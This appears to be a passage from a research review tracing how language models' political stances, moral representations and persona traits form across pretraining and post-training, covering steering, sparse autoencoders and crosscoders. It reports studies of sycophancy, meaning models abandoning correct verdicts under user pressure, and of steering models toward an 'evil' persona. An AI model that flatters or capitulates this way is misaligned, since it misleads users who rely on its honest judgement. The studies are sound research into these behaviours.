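The models' stances were measured using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 2,160 answers sampled for each statement over many wordings. Stances run from −1 to 1. Across the eight issues, the OLMo 3 base model's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with those of its pretraining data. The correlation was 0.96 between the SFT model and the SFT data, and 0.93 between the DPO model and the DPO data. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, and many of its answers were invalid.

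Ceron and colleagues conclude that a model's political stances already match those of its training data after pretraining. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the four corpora used to build base models closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. Falcon 2 would therefore probably match the Pile almost as well as its own corpus. The models and the data clearly share a political pattern, but any model whose answers followed typical opinion on the web would share it too, whichever corpus it had learned from.

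### Whether the findings conflict

A base model can score near the centre and still correlate strongly with left-leaning data, because correlation ignores the size of the numbers. The stances below are invented. The last row averages the four issues after reversing the sign of the two policies associated with the right, so a positive figure means the model leans left.

| Issue | Pretraining data | Base model | Tuned model |
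| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger welfare state | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| More environmental protection | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Law and order | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average lean to the left | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The base model's correlation with the data is 1, but its lean is only a fifth as strong. A researcher who looked at the averages would conclude that tuning created the lean, while one who looked at the correlation would conclude that pretraining did. The real OLMo 3 models match this pattern fairly well. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model took the same side as the tuned ones, but more weakly, and that its stance on two of the eight issues was indistinguishable from zero.

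An average near the centre can also hide firm positions that cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues found that their base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. More than 85 per cent of a model's most frequent answers stayed the same when the order of the options changed, so the models were not answering at random. But counting only the most frequent answer treats a slight preference the same as a strong one. Habitual agreement could also produce the same pattern, because a model that supported every proposal, whatever the order of the options, would give stable answers that were a mixture of liberal and conservative.

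Aldahoul and colleagues also report that tuning made the models' opinions more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and computed the variance, where a lower figure means more consistency. With only these two values, the variance depends entirely on the average answer m:

variance = 1 − m².

When a model goes from an even mix to 80 per cent liberal answers, its average moves from 0 to −0.6, and that shift alone lowers the variance from 1 to 0.64. The greater consistency is therefore largely a result of the leftward shift.

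The measurements are compatible, but the researchers disagree about what explains them. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the partisan lean mainly to post-training, while Ceron and colleagues trace the pattern to pretraining. Testing OLMo 3 can't distinguish these explanations, because its pretraining and post-training data favor the same side on all eight issues. The tuned model would show the same pattern whether it kept opinions from the web or learned them again from its post-training examples.

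A better test would use an issue on which the datasets differ, and law and order comes closest. The stance in the DPO data differs from that in most of the other datasets, which are all close to neutral, yet the OLMo models' stance stayed weak at every stage. This is only one issue, but it suggests that counting the opinions in a dataset is a poor way to predict what a model learns from it, at least for DPO, which trains on the difference between two answers. Researchers can test this directly by controlling the mixture of opinions in the fine-tuning data.

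### Separating tuning from size and model family

Comparisons across models from different developers mix the effect of tuning with the effects of other differences, such as size. The evidence on size is inconsistent. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Exler and colleagues in which larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties, whereas Faulborn and colleagues found little effect of size among tuned models. In principle, a regression over many models can estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed.

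Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, set up such a regression for 106 models. Their outcome is not a position between left and right. They used 242 questions from the World Values Survey to score each model on the ten basic values in the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include power, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). For each value they fit the equation

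score = β₀ + β₁ log(number of parameters) + β₂ (tuned) + β₃ (family) + error,

where "tuned" is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. The coefficient β₂ is then the average difference between tuned and base models of the same size and family. If it were 0.1 for universalism, tuning would go with a score 0.1 higher. The coefficient β₁ gives the effect of size, and β₃ stands for the differences between families, such as Llama and Qwen.

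Zhang and colleagues print the equation without its fitted coefficients, but they give figures for 24 pairs of base and tuned Qwen and Llama models. They plotted the value scores of models and human survey respondents on a two-dimensional map and measured how far each model's average was from the human average. Tuning increased the distance in 13 pairs and reduced it in 11. For Llama 3.1 8B the distance rose from 1.7 to 7.7, and for Qwen3 8B it fell from 5.6 to 1.8. The map distorts distances, so the exact figures mean little, but the effect of tuning clearly varied from model to model.

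This is a problem for the equation, which assumes that tuning shifts every family by the same amount, so opposite shifts in two families could cancel out in β₂. Estimating a separate tuning effect for each family would fix this, provided the data include both base and tuned models from that family. Developers of commercial models often release only the tuned version. For those families, the regression can't separate the effects of tuning and family, and it must also use estimates of the models' size.

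### Which data caused the change

Even a clean comparison of a base model with its tuned version measures only the combined effect of everything the developer did between the two. OLMo 3's heavily skewed SFT data are an obvious possible source of a left lean, but examples with no political content could cause the same shift. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* cites a finding by Fulay and colleagues that optimizing for truthfulness strengthened the left lean of larger models. A developer who removed every political document from the post-training data might therefore still get a left-leaning assistant.

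Post-training also works through data, much of it written by other models, so the title of Bladon and Bent's paper draws a false contrast between humans and data. Their comparison is evidence against the simplest account of pretraining, in which a corpus with a lot of Chinese text makes a model favour China. They acknowledge that the base models could have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't bring out.

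Tuning may also change answers to direct questions more than it changes other behaviour. In research that Weeber and colleagues review, additional preference optimization reduced explicit social bias but left implicit bias in place. Nearly all the political comparisons use explicit questions about policy, so a large shift in the answers may not mean an equally large shift in how a model summarises the news or describes a politician.

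### Base models that have seen assistant text

Comparing a base model with its tuned version assumes that the base model has had no training as an assistant. This was already uncertain in 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues warned that some models they had classed as base models, such as j1-grande, might have had instruction tuning. If a base model has already absorbed some of an assistant's opinions, the difference between the two versions will understate the effect of assistant training, and researchers will wrongly attribute the rest to ordinary web text.

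According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen 2.5, the developers used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter and balance the pretraining data, and larger tuned models to generate some of the synthetic text in it (cited in Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*). Filtering can pass on a tuned model's preferences by favouring some documents over others, and synthetic text puts the tuned model's own writing into the corpus.

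Gupta and colleagues found that the Qwen 2.5 7B base model behaves unusually. They gave five pairs of base and tuned models questions with a misleading cue, such as a remark that a wrong answer is correct, and counted how often each model switched from the right answer to the suggested one. Four of the base models switched between 0.2 and 4 per cent as often as their tuned versions, but the Qwen base model switched about one and a half times as often as its tuned version, in 5,580 cases against roughly 3,680. They suggest that the pretraining data may have contributed to this result, but they could not test it.

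The same base model looked quite ordinary in the political comparisons. It was near the centre on the American survey questions and close to neutral on China, and tuning shifted it more than any other model on both. Assistant text may have made the base model more open to misleading hints, but it doesn't seem to have given it the tuned model's political opinions.

The base version of GLM 4 9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had much stronger preferences between countries than the other six base models that Bladon and Bent tested, and tuning weakened those preferences. Bladon and Bent suspected that the base version had already been trained on instruction data, and they excluded it from their finding that base models are nearly neutral. They may be right, but without other evidence of instruction data their reasoning is close to circular, because any base model with strong opinions could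 be excluded in the same way.

Contamination could also affect the contrary evidence from Ceron and colleagues. The OLMo 3 base model they tested had been through midtraining, which included instructions and answers. Of their three base models, Pythia is the least likely to have been trained on text from modern chatbots, because its corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020. It also showed the weakest political pattern, with no clear stance on four of the eight issues and slight support for a restrictive migration policy. Assistant text in the newer corpora would explain this, but so would Pythia's many invalid answers. Running the same test on an OLMo 3 checkpoint from before midtraining would show whether the left-leaning pattern was present before the model was trained on that stage's instruction data.

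## Comparing the internal representations of base and tuned models

A base model whose answers to moral questions are close to evenly split may still distinguish cruel acts from kind ones internally. If it does, post-training didn't have to teach the distinction and may only have changed how the model uses it. Researchers can check this by comparing the activations of the base and tuned models.

### Extracting a trait direction

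At each layer of the network, the activation for a token is a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. To find the direction for a trait, a researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in the trait, averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

v = average activation on texts with the trait − average activation on texts without it.

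Averaging cancels out most of what varies within each set, such as the topic of a particular text. But any systematic difference between the sets becomes part of the direction, so the sets should differ only in the trait.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used ready-made short scenarios based on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They recorded the activation at the last token of each scenario, using about 200 scenarios per foundation. For comparison, they used scenarios about the other foundations or about breaches of social convention that are odd rather than immoral.

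The model can also write the texts itself. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* to extract persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits. They gave the model a description of a man called Alex, malicious in one version and kind in the other, and had it continue phrases such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". Another model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both and averaged the activations over the generated tokens. The third-person description suits base models, which have little or no training in following instructions.

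### A direction that post-training rotates

Because a tuned model starts from the base model's parameters, a researcher can extract the corresponding direction from each model and compare the two. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with these averages:

| | Texts about wrongdoing | Neutral texts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Tuned model | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |

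The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To compute it, multiply the matching coordinates, add the results and divide by the two lengths, which here are 2 and 5:

cosine = (2 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (2 × 5) = 0.8.

Post-training has rotated the direction by about 37 degrees. It has also increased the distance between the two groups of texts from 2 to 5, but the cosine does not measure this change. A researcher who measured the tuned model along the base model's direction would find a distance of only 4.

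The old direction still partly works in the tuned model. A step of length 1 along it moves the activation 0.8 along the new direction and 0.6 perpendicular to it. Even a cosine of 0.3 can be meaningful in a large model, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions, though, so unrelated directions in a model can have a cosine outside that range.

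### Steering

A direction that separates two kinds of text might have no influence on what the model writes. Steering tests this by adding the direction to the activations while the model is generating text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use

h′ = h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖,

where h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c is the strength. If c is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. They then measure how much the trait score of the model's answers rises.

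Any large disturbance might change the answers, so the experiment included two controls of the same size as the real directions. One was a random direction, and the other was made from the same texts as the real direction but with the "with" and "without" labels shuffled. The real directions changed the scores three to ten times as much as the controls did.

### Comparing models feature by feature

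Trait directions can only find differences that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that breaks activations down into thousands of features without being told what to look for. It approximates each activation as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero for any given token, so that each feature ideally stands for one concept. Yu and colleagues found, for example, that some care features in Llama 3.1 8B respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

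A researcher can compare two models by running the same texts through both and applying the same SAE. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the SAE frozen, so any difference in the features comes from the models. This requires the SAE to work on both models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream 7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, and found that an SAE trained on the base version worked about as well on the tuned version as one trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

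A frozen SAE has no feature for a concept that only the tuned model has. A crosscoder instead learns one set of features for both models. Each feature has a single activation strength but two vectors, one per model. If the base model's vector has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that features a crosscoder identifies as tuned-only often represent concepts the base model already has. The standard crosscoder penalizes the length of each feature's directions, which can shrink the base direction to zero even though the base model has a weaker form of the concept. It can also represent the same concept with one feature in the tuned model and a combination of others in the base model.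 They measured how well each of the 3,176 supposedly tuned-only features explained the base model's activations, and found that most were not specific to the tuned model. Earlier comparisons of this kind may therefore have exaggerated what post-training adds.

A crosscoder that instead keeps only the most active features largely avoided these errors. Its tuned-only features included several that respond to different reasons for refusing a request, one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own experiences. About 40 per cent of the tuned-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether post-training had created the tuned-only features or had changed when existing features become active, so they could not attribute them to pretraining or post-training.

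The features also miss much of the difference between the models. When Minder and colleagues added all of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the tuned model, they closed 59 per cent of the gap between the models' predictions over whole responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap. Subtle changes are even harder to capture. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find many of the changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

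Crosscoders can also compare models that have no common base. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen3 8B, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the Chinese Communist Party feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off. Since both models were tuned, the result doesn't show which stage produced either feature. The same comparison between two base models could show whether such features are already present after pretraining.

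### Moral distinctions before and after post-training

Yu and colleagues tested their moral directions in seven pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They computed how far each post's activation lay along a direction, then measured how many standard deviations separated the moral posts from a baseline of social conventions.

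Yu and colleagues could distinguish all five foundations in all seven base models, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. The smallest distances show only weak separation. They report that a moral post scored above a baseline item more than 55 per cent of the time in every case, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They also took each distance from the layer where it was largest, which made finding a separation more likely.

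Post-training affected the models differently. The table shows the change in distance and the effect of steering, measured as the slope of a moral questionnaire score against steering strength.

| Model | Change in distance after tuning | Effect of steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care rose by 0.35 | Rose from 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity rose by 0.25 | Rose from 0.13 to 2.62 |
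| Qwen 2.5 7B | All five fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Fell by a factor of about two to four |

In Llama 3.1 70B, no distance changed by more than 0.14. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively changes a moral structure that pretraining created. Their data support this for the five distinctions they measured, but they also say that the structure emerges from predicting natural language alone. Qwen 2.5 7B, the base model with the strongest separation, is weak evidence for that because earlier tuned models helped filter and write its pretraining data.

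Early checkpoints of OLMo 3 are better evidence, because they come from before midtraining added instructions and answers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) extracted a moral direction from each of three datasets by subtracting the average activation on neutral texts from the average on moral ones. The three directions span a three-dimensional moral subspace. The table gives the cosine between this subspace at each checkpoint and the one at the end of pretraining.

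| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Cosine |
| --- | --- |
| Step 1,000 of pretraining | 0.869 |
| End of pretraining | 0.999 |
| After SFT | 0.757 |
| After DPO | 0.757 |
| During reinforcement learning | 0.757 to 0.759 |

The first figure is the most informative about pretraining. By step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens (less than a thousandth of the total), the subspace was already close to its final orientation. The 0.999 figure means little because it compares the end of pretraining with itself or something very close to it.

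SFT then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the later stages left it in place, but a constant cosine with the base model doesn't prove this. In more than two dimensions, a direction can move a long way while keeping the same angle to a fixed one, as a clock hand does relative to its axle. Comparing the SFT and DPO models directly would show whether the subspace moved between them. The rotation also doesn't show whether or how the model's moral judgements changed.

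### Trait directions from early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether persona vectors from early checkpoints can still steer the finished assistant. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and used each vector to steer both the checkpoint it came from and the tuned models.

The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. At 21 billion tokens, the steered model completed a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors by writing that he would have to kill them. Humour appeared later than the other traits and was still weak at the end of pretraining.

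Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the fully tuned OLMo 3, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Even a single checkpoint has no unique direction for evil. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the vector from descriptions, dialogues and stories, the three versions had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each could steer the model. The versions also produced different kinds of evil. The one from dialogues, for example, produced less sadism. A low cosine similarity between vectors from two checkpoints may therefore mean that the vectors express different aspects of a trait, rather than that training replaced one representation with another.

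The effects were often modest. In the final base model, steering with the vector from descriptions raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100, and scores varied widely between answers.

SFT reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness. The effect on evil and sycophancy fell after DPO, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to preferences against harmful content. That is plausible, but many of OLMo 3's DPO pairs contrast a large model's answer with a very small model's, so the drop could also be a side effect of training for competence.

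The experiment was repeated on Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model whose first available checkpoint comes after 1.4 per cent of pretraining. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy again transferred to the tuned model. But vectors for evil had almost no effect on it when they came from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, out of 15 trillion in total. The steering strength for evil was 0.3 in the tuned Apertus and 0.55 in the tuned OLMo, which may explain part of the difference between the two models' results.

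### A repertoire of characters

These results fit the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. To predict text written by and about many kinds of people, a model has to learn how those people behave. Pretraining therefore gives it a repertoire of characters, real and fictional, including AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the resulting model behaves.

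More formally, *the persona selection model* treats the repertoire as a probability distribution over characters and each post-training example as evidence about which character the Assistant is. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

Suppose the Assistant is either a flatterer, who would praise a bad poem with probability 0.8, or a candid critic, who would do so with probability 0.2. Each post-training example of such praise multiplies the odds of a flatterer by 4, so three examples multiply them by 64. If pretraining made the two characters equally likely, the three examples raise the probability of a flatterer from 50 to 98 per cent. If pretraining gave the flatterer only a 1 per cent chance, they raise it to 39 per cent.

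If the account is right, the same post-training should affect different base models differently. The effects differ when measured in percentage points but not in log odds, where the examples add log 64 in both cases.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. Marks and colleagues point out that SAEs trained on base models typically work on tuned ones, and that the same features are active for the Assistant and for characters in stories. A panic feature, for instance, was active both when Claude 3.5 Haiku faced a shutdown threat and when it processed descriptions of panicking people. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion probes were as accurate on base models as on tuned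 ones, although tuning rearranged the models' internal representations of emotions. Other researchers have traced persona features to particular web documents.

Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns in post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the evidence in favour of their account. The features found only in the tuned version of Gemma 2 may be examples of what researchers miss as a result, unless they too are old features put to new use. The account allows for new abilities, such as learning the syntax for using tools, and doesn't claim to explain everything an assistant does, so it is hard to refute with any single example. It is easier to test the account's claim that fine-tuning a model on a narrow behaviour will also produce other behaviours typical of the same kind of character.

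### Representing a value and acting on it

A model can represent a moral distinction without favouring either side of it. To predict the text of a novel, it has to distinguish the villain from the hero, whichever one the finished assistant will behave like. By the definition used so far, a value is a tendency to take one side, so finding a direction for cruelty in a base model doesn't show that the model has a value. The OLMo 3 base model had a direction for evil that worked for steering, but it scored only 1.6 out of 100 for evil without steering.

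Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model would predict coin flips in favour of tasks that the tuned model prefers. They wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between a task the tuned model likes and one it dislikes, and stopped the text just before the result. In one version, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The tuned model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, it consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task. The base model usually gave each side about 50 per cent. It could very likely distinguish the poisoning from the dice question, but this had no visible effect on its prediction. A model that simply predicts a fair coin would give the same result, so the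 test may miss preferences that the base model would show elsewhere.

Steering addresses part of the objection. If adding a direction reliably changes the output, the network's later layers respond to it, so it is more than a pattern researchers can detect. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation that Yu and colleagues tested, questionnaire scores rose and fell almost linearly with steering strength, although they chose the layer that responded best. Steering with ten SAE features instead of the whole direction worked at least as well in 17 of 20 cases.

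This does not show whether the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered. An added vector half as long as the activation may push the network into states it rarely reaches on its own. A stricter test is to remove the direction and check whether the ordinary behaviour disappears.

The choice of which behaviour to measure also matters. Yu and colleagues measured ratings on questionnaires about morality, values and politics, but a model that rates compassion more highly may not act more compassionately. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored free text, which is closer to conduct, but the base models' text was about what Alex would do.

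Steering also doesn't explain why a model takes the side it does by default. The same direction can make a model more cruel or less so. Finding that direction early in pretraining shows when the model began to represent the difference, but not when it began to prefer one side. To find out when the preference formed, a researcher could ask successive checkpoints the same neutral questions, measure where the unsteered answers fall along the direction, and check whether the model's choices shift when those measurements do. Researchers already use such measurements to score fine-tuning data before training on it.

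## Following a value through the checkpoints of training

By testing checkpoints saved between the base model and its tuned version, a researcher can find out whether a value shifted in the first steps of supervised fine-tuning or the last steps of reinforcement learning, or whether it rose and then fell back. Comparing only the base and tuned models can't show this. If the developer has published the checkpoints, running the same test on each takes little more effort than a before-and-after comparison.

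### Choosing the checkpoints

The most useful checkpoints are those at the end of each stage, because comparing two consecutive ones shows what changed during a single stage. Checkpoints within a stage narrow down when a change happened, but only to the interval between two checkpoints. It makes sense to space them closely right after the training data change and at the start of pretraining. OLMo 3's moral subspace, for example, was already close to its final orientation after less than a thousandth of pretraining.

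Checking comprehension is especially important for early checkpoints, because otherwise a value can seem to emerge when the model has only learned to take the test. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) guard against this by first giving each checkpoint 102 moral stories with known answers. A checkpoint passes if it rates the wrong act as worse in at least 80 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one acceptable act.

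### Measuring how far and how fast a value moves

Bhatia and colleagues did their own post-training, so they could save checkpoints as often as they liked. Their measure of a value, described earlier, is the average probability that an answer on a topic supports, opposes or stays neutral. They track it with two numbers. The drift magnitude of a stance is the change in its probability over a stage:

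drift magnitude = probability at the end − probability at the start.

The drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the probability gets close to its most extreme value:

drift time = steps needed to come within the 95% confidence interval of the peak (or low point) / total steps.

Suppose the probability of a neutral answer develops like this (the figures are invented):

| Step | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
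| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a neutral answer | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The drift magnitude is 0.58 − 0.20 = 0.38. If the confidence interval around the peak of 0.60 runs from 0.54 to 0.66, the model reaches that interval by step 500, so the drift time is 500 / 6,000, or about 0.08.

The magnitude depends only on the endpoints, so a stance whose probability rises and then returns to where it began has a magnitude of zero. The drift time depends on the peak. A short drift time means little when the magnitude is small, because a probability that hardly moves is close to its peak from the start.

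### Supervised fine-tuning sets the stance

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, separately on each of two datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

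The models' stances changed quickly anyway. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, or 9 per cent of training. Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so this is roughly the first checkpoint, and the shift may have finished much sooner. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, its neutrality rose by only 0.01, while its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

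The models moved towards the stances in their data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. Both runs started from the same base model, which is good evidence that the datasets caused the difference between them, though WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca.

It is less clear that WildChat taught the model a value. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of its neutral examples and classed 62 per cent as refusals and 38 per cent as balanced discussion. The model may mostly have learned to decline to answer, which the stance measure counts as neutrality.

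### Preference data with and without a difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three algorithms, DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model and penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. SimPO (simple preference optimization) resembles DPO but makes no comparison with the starting model.

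They report minimal or no drift. This description fits their results on abortion with UltraFeedback, where no stance moved by more than 0.13. It fits the climate change results less well, since PPO raised support for action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

The effects are probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances. They differ in length, tone or style, so training on them teaches a model little about which side to take. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

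| Topic | PPO, support preferred | PPO, opposition preferred | DPO, support preferred | DPO, opposition preferred | SimPO, support preferred | SimPO, opposition preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Climate change action | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

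DPO can overturn what SFT established when the preferred and rejected responses differ clearly in values. On abortion, the SFT model was almost entirely neutral, and DPO moved it nearly all the way to whichever stance the preference data favored. This result doesn't fit well with Bhatia and colleagues' description of DPO as amplifying stances the SFT model already leaned towards and only partly instilling others.

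They attribute the differences between algorithms to the algorithms' objectives. PPO's penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and SimPO stops increasing the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a fixed margin. But they also trained DPO at twenty times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of the difference.

PPO sometimes had larger effects. The paper reports that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 in models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca. It gives identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen versions, so one set is probably a copying error, but at least one of the two models seems to have shifted substantially.

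Bhatia and colleagues deliberately leave out pretraining. They conclude that SFT is the main source of a model's values, but they compare it only with preference optimization. To learn what values a model had before SFT, researchers have to test checkpoints from pretraining.

### Sycophancy from early pretraining to the finished assistant

Huang and Cai tracked sycophancy through training, defining it as the tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion or an objection but no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, where a lineage is the path from one base model's pretraining to one released model. Of these checkpoints, 504 came from pretraining.

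Each trial begins with a short first-person story. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable, and Huang and Cai insert a verdict as if the model had already given it. They run every story with both verdicts. Because all checkpoints start from the same inserted verdict, a difference between two checkpoints can't come from different initial answers.

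The user then replies with an opposing opinion, with a challenge such as "Are you sure?", or with a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. The model gives a second verdict, which Huang and Cai read from the probabilities of the two answer words. Their measure of capitulation is

capitulation = flip rate after an opposing opinion − flip rate after the neutral remark,

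averaged over both planted verdicts. The neutral remark matters because some models abandon a planted verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B did so 46 per cent of the time, which is close to tossing a coin.

At that point its capitulation score was 0.24. After 2,000 steps of midtraining, about 4 per cent of the stage that introduces instructions with answers into OLMo 3's training data, the score was 0.59. The score rose because the flip rate after an opposing opinion increased from about 0.70 to 0.91, while the flip rate after the neutral remark fell from 0.46 to about 0.32. So around two-fifths of the increase came from the model keeping its verdict more often when nobody pressed it.

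When the user gave an opinion in the first message, before any verdict, the model followed it about as much before midtraining as after those 2,000 steps. The model therefore already tended to adopt a user's opinion, and during midtraining it became more likely to drop an earlier verdict in favor of one.

Other lineages developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way at its first available checkpoint and showed no clear trend over the next 52. Apertus 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT. Its pretraining data also contained some instruction-style text, so such text doesn't always produce the jump seen in OLMo 3.

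In most lineages, sycophancy was present before post-training began. Capitulation typically rose or fell by about 0.11 between the base model and the finished assistant. For OLMo 3 7B, the Instruct version was less sycophantic than the base model, while the Think version was more sycophantic. This counts against the common view that preference training creates sycophancy.

### The same amount of sycophancy on different questions

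Huang and Cai also tested whether the released model gives way on the same questions as earlier checkpoints, by measuring how well a checkpoint's question-by-question pattern predicts the released model's.

Part of any such pattern has little to do with pressure, since models flip more easily on some stories than on others even after the neutral remark. Huang and Cai first predict the released model's pattern from the checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then add the checkpoint's responses to pressure and measure how much the prediction improves on stories held out from the fitting:

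improvement = 1 − (error with the responses to pressure / error without them).

A score of 0 means the responses to pressure remove none of the remaining error, and 1 means they remove all of it. The table gives the scores for opposing opinions. A sibling is a model with the same base but different post-training.

| Released model | Base model | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
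| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The base models predict almost nothing about the later pattern, most of which forms during SFT and DPO. Models fine-tuned from the same base can differ sharply on a single story. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both come from Llama 3.1 8B, but in the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's flip rate from 0.12 to 0.94 and Meta's only from 0.49 to 0.60.

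"Almost nothing" applies only to what remains after adjusting for the answers given without pressure. In three lineages that Huang and Cai examined in detail, those answers at some pretraining checkpoints explained, on their own, 30 to 45 per cent of the variation in where the released model gives way. Pretraining therefore does affect where a model gives way, mainly by affecting which verdicts are easy to change.

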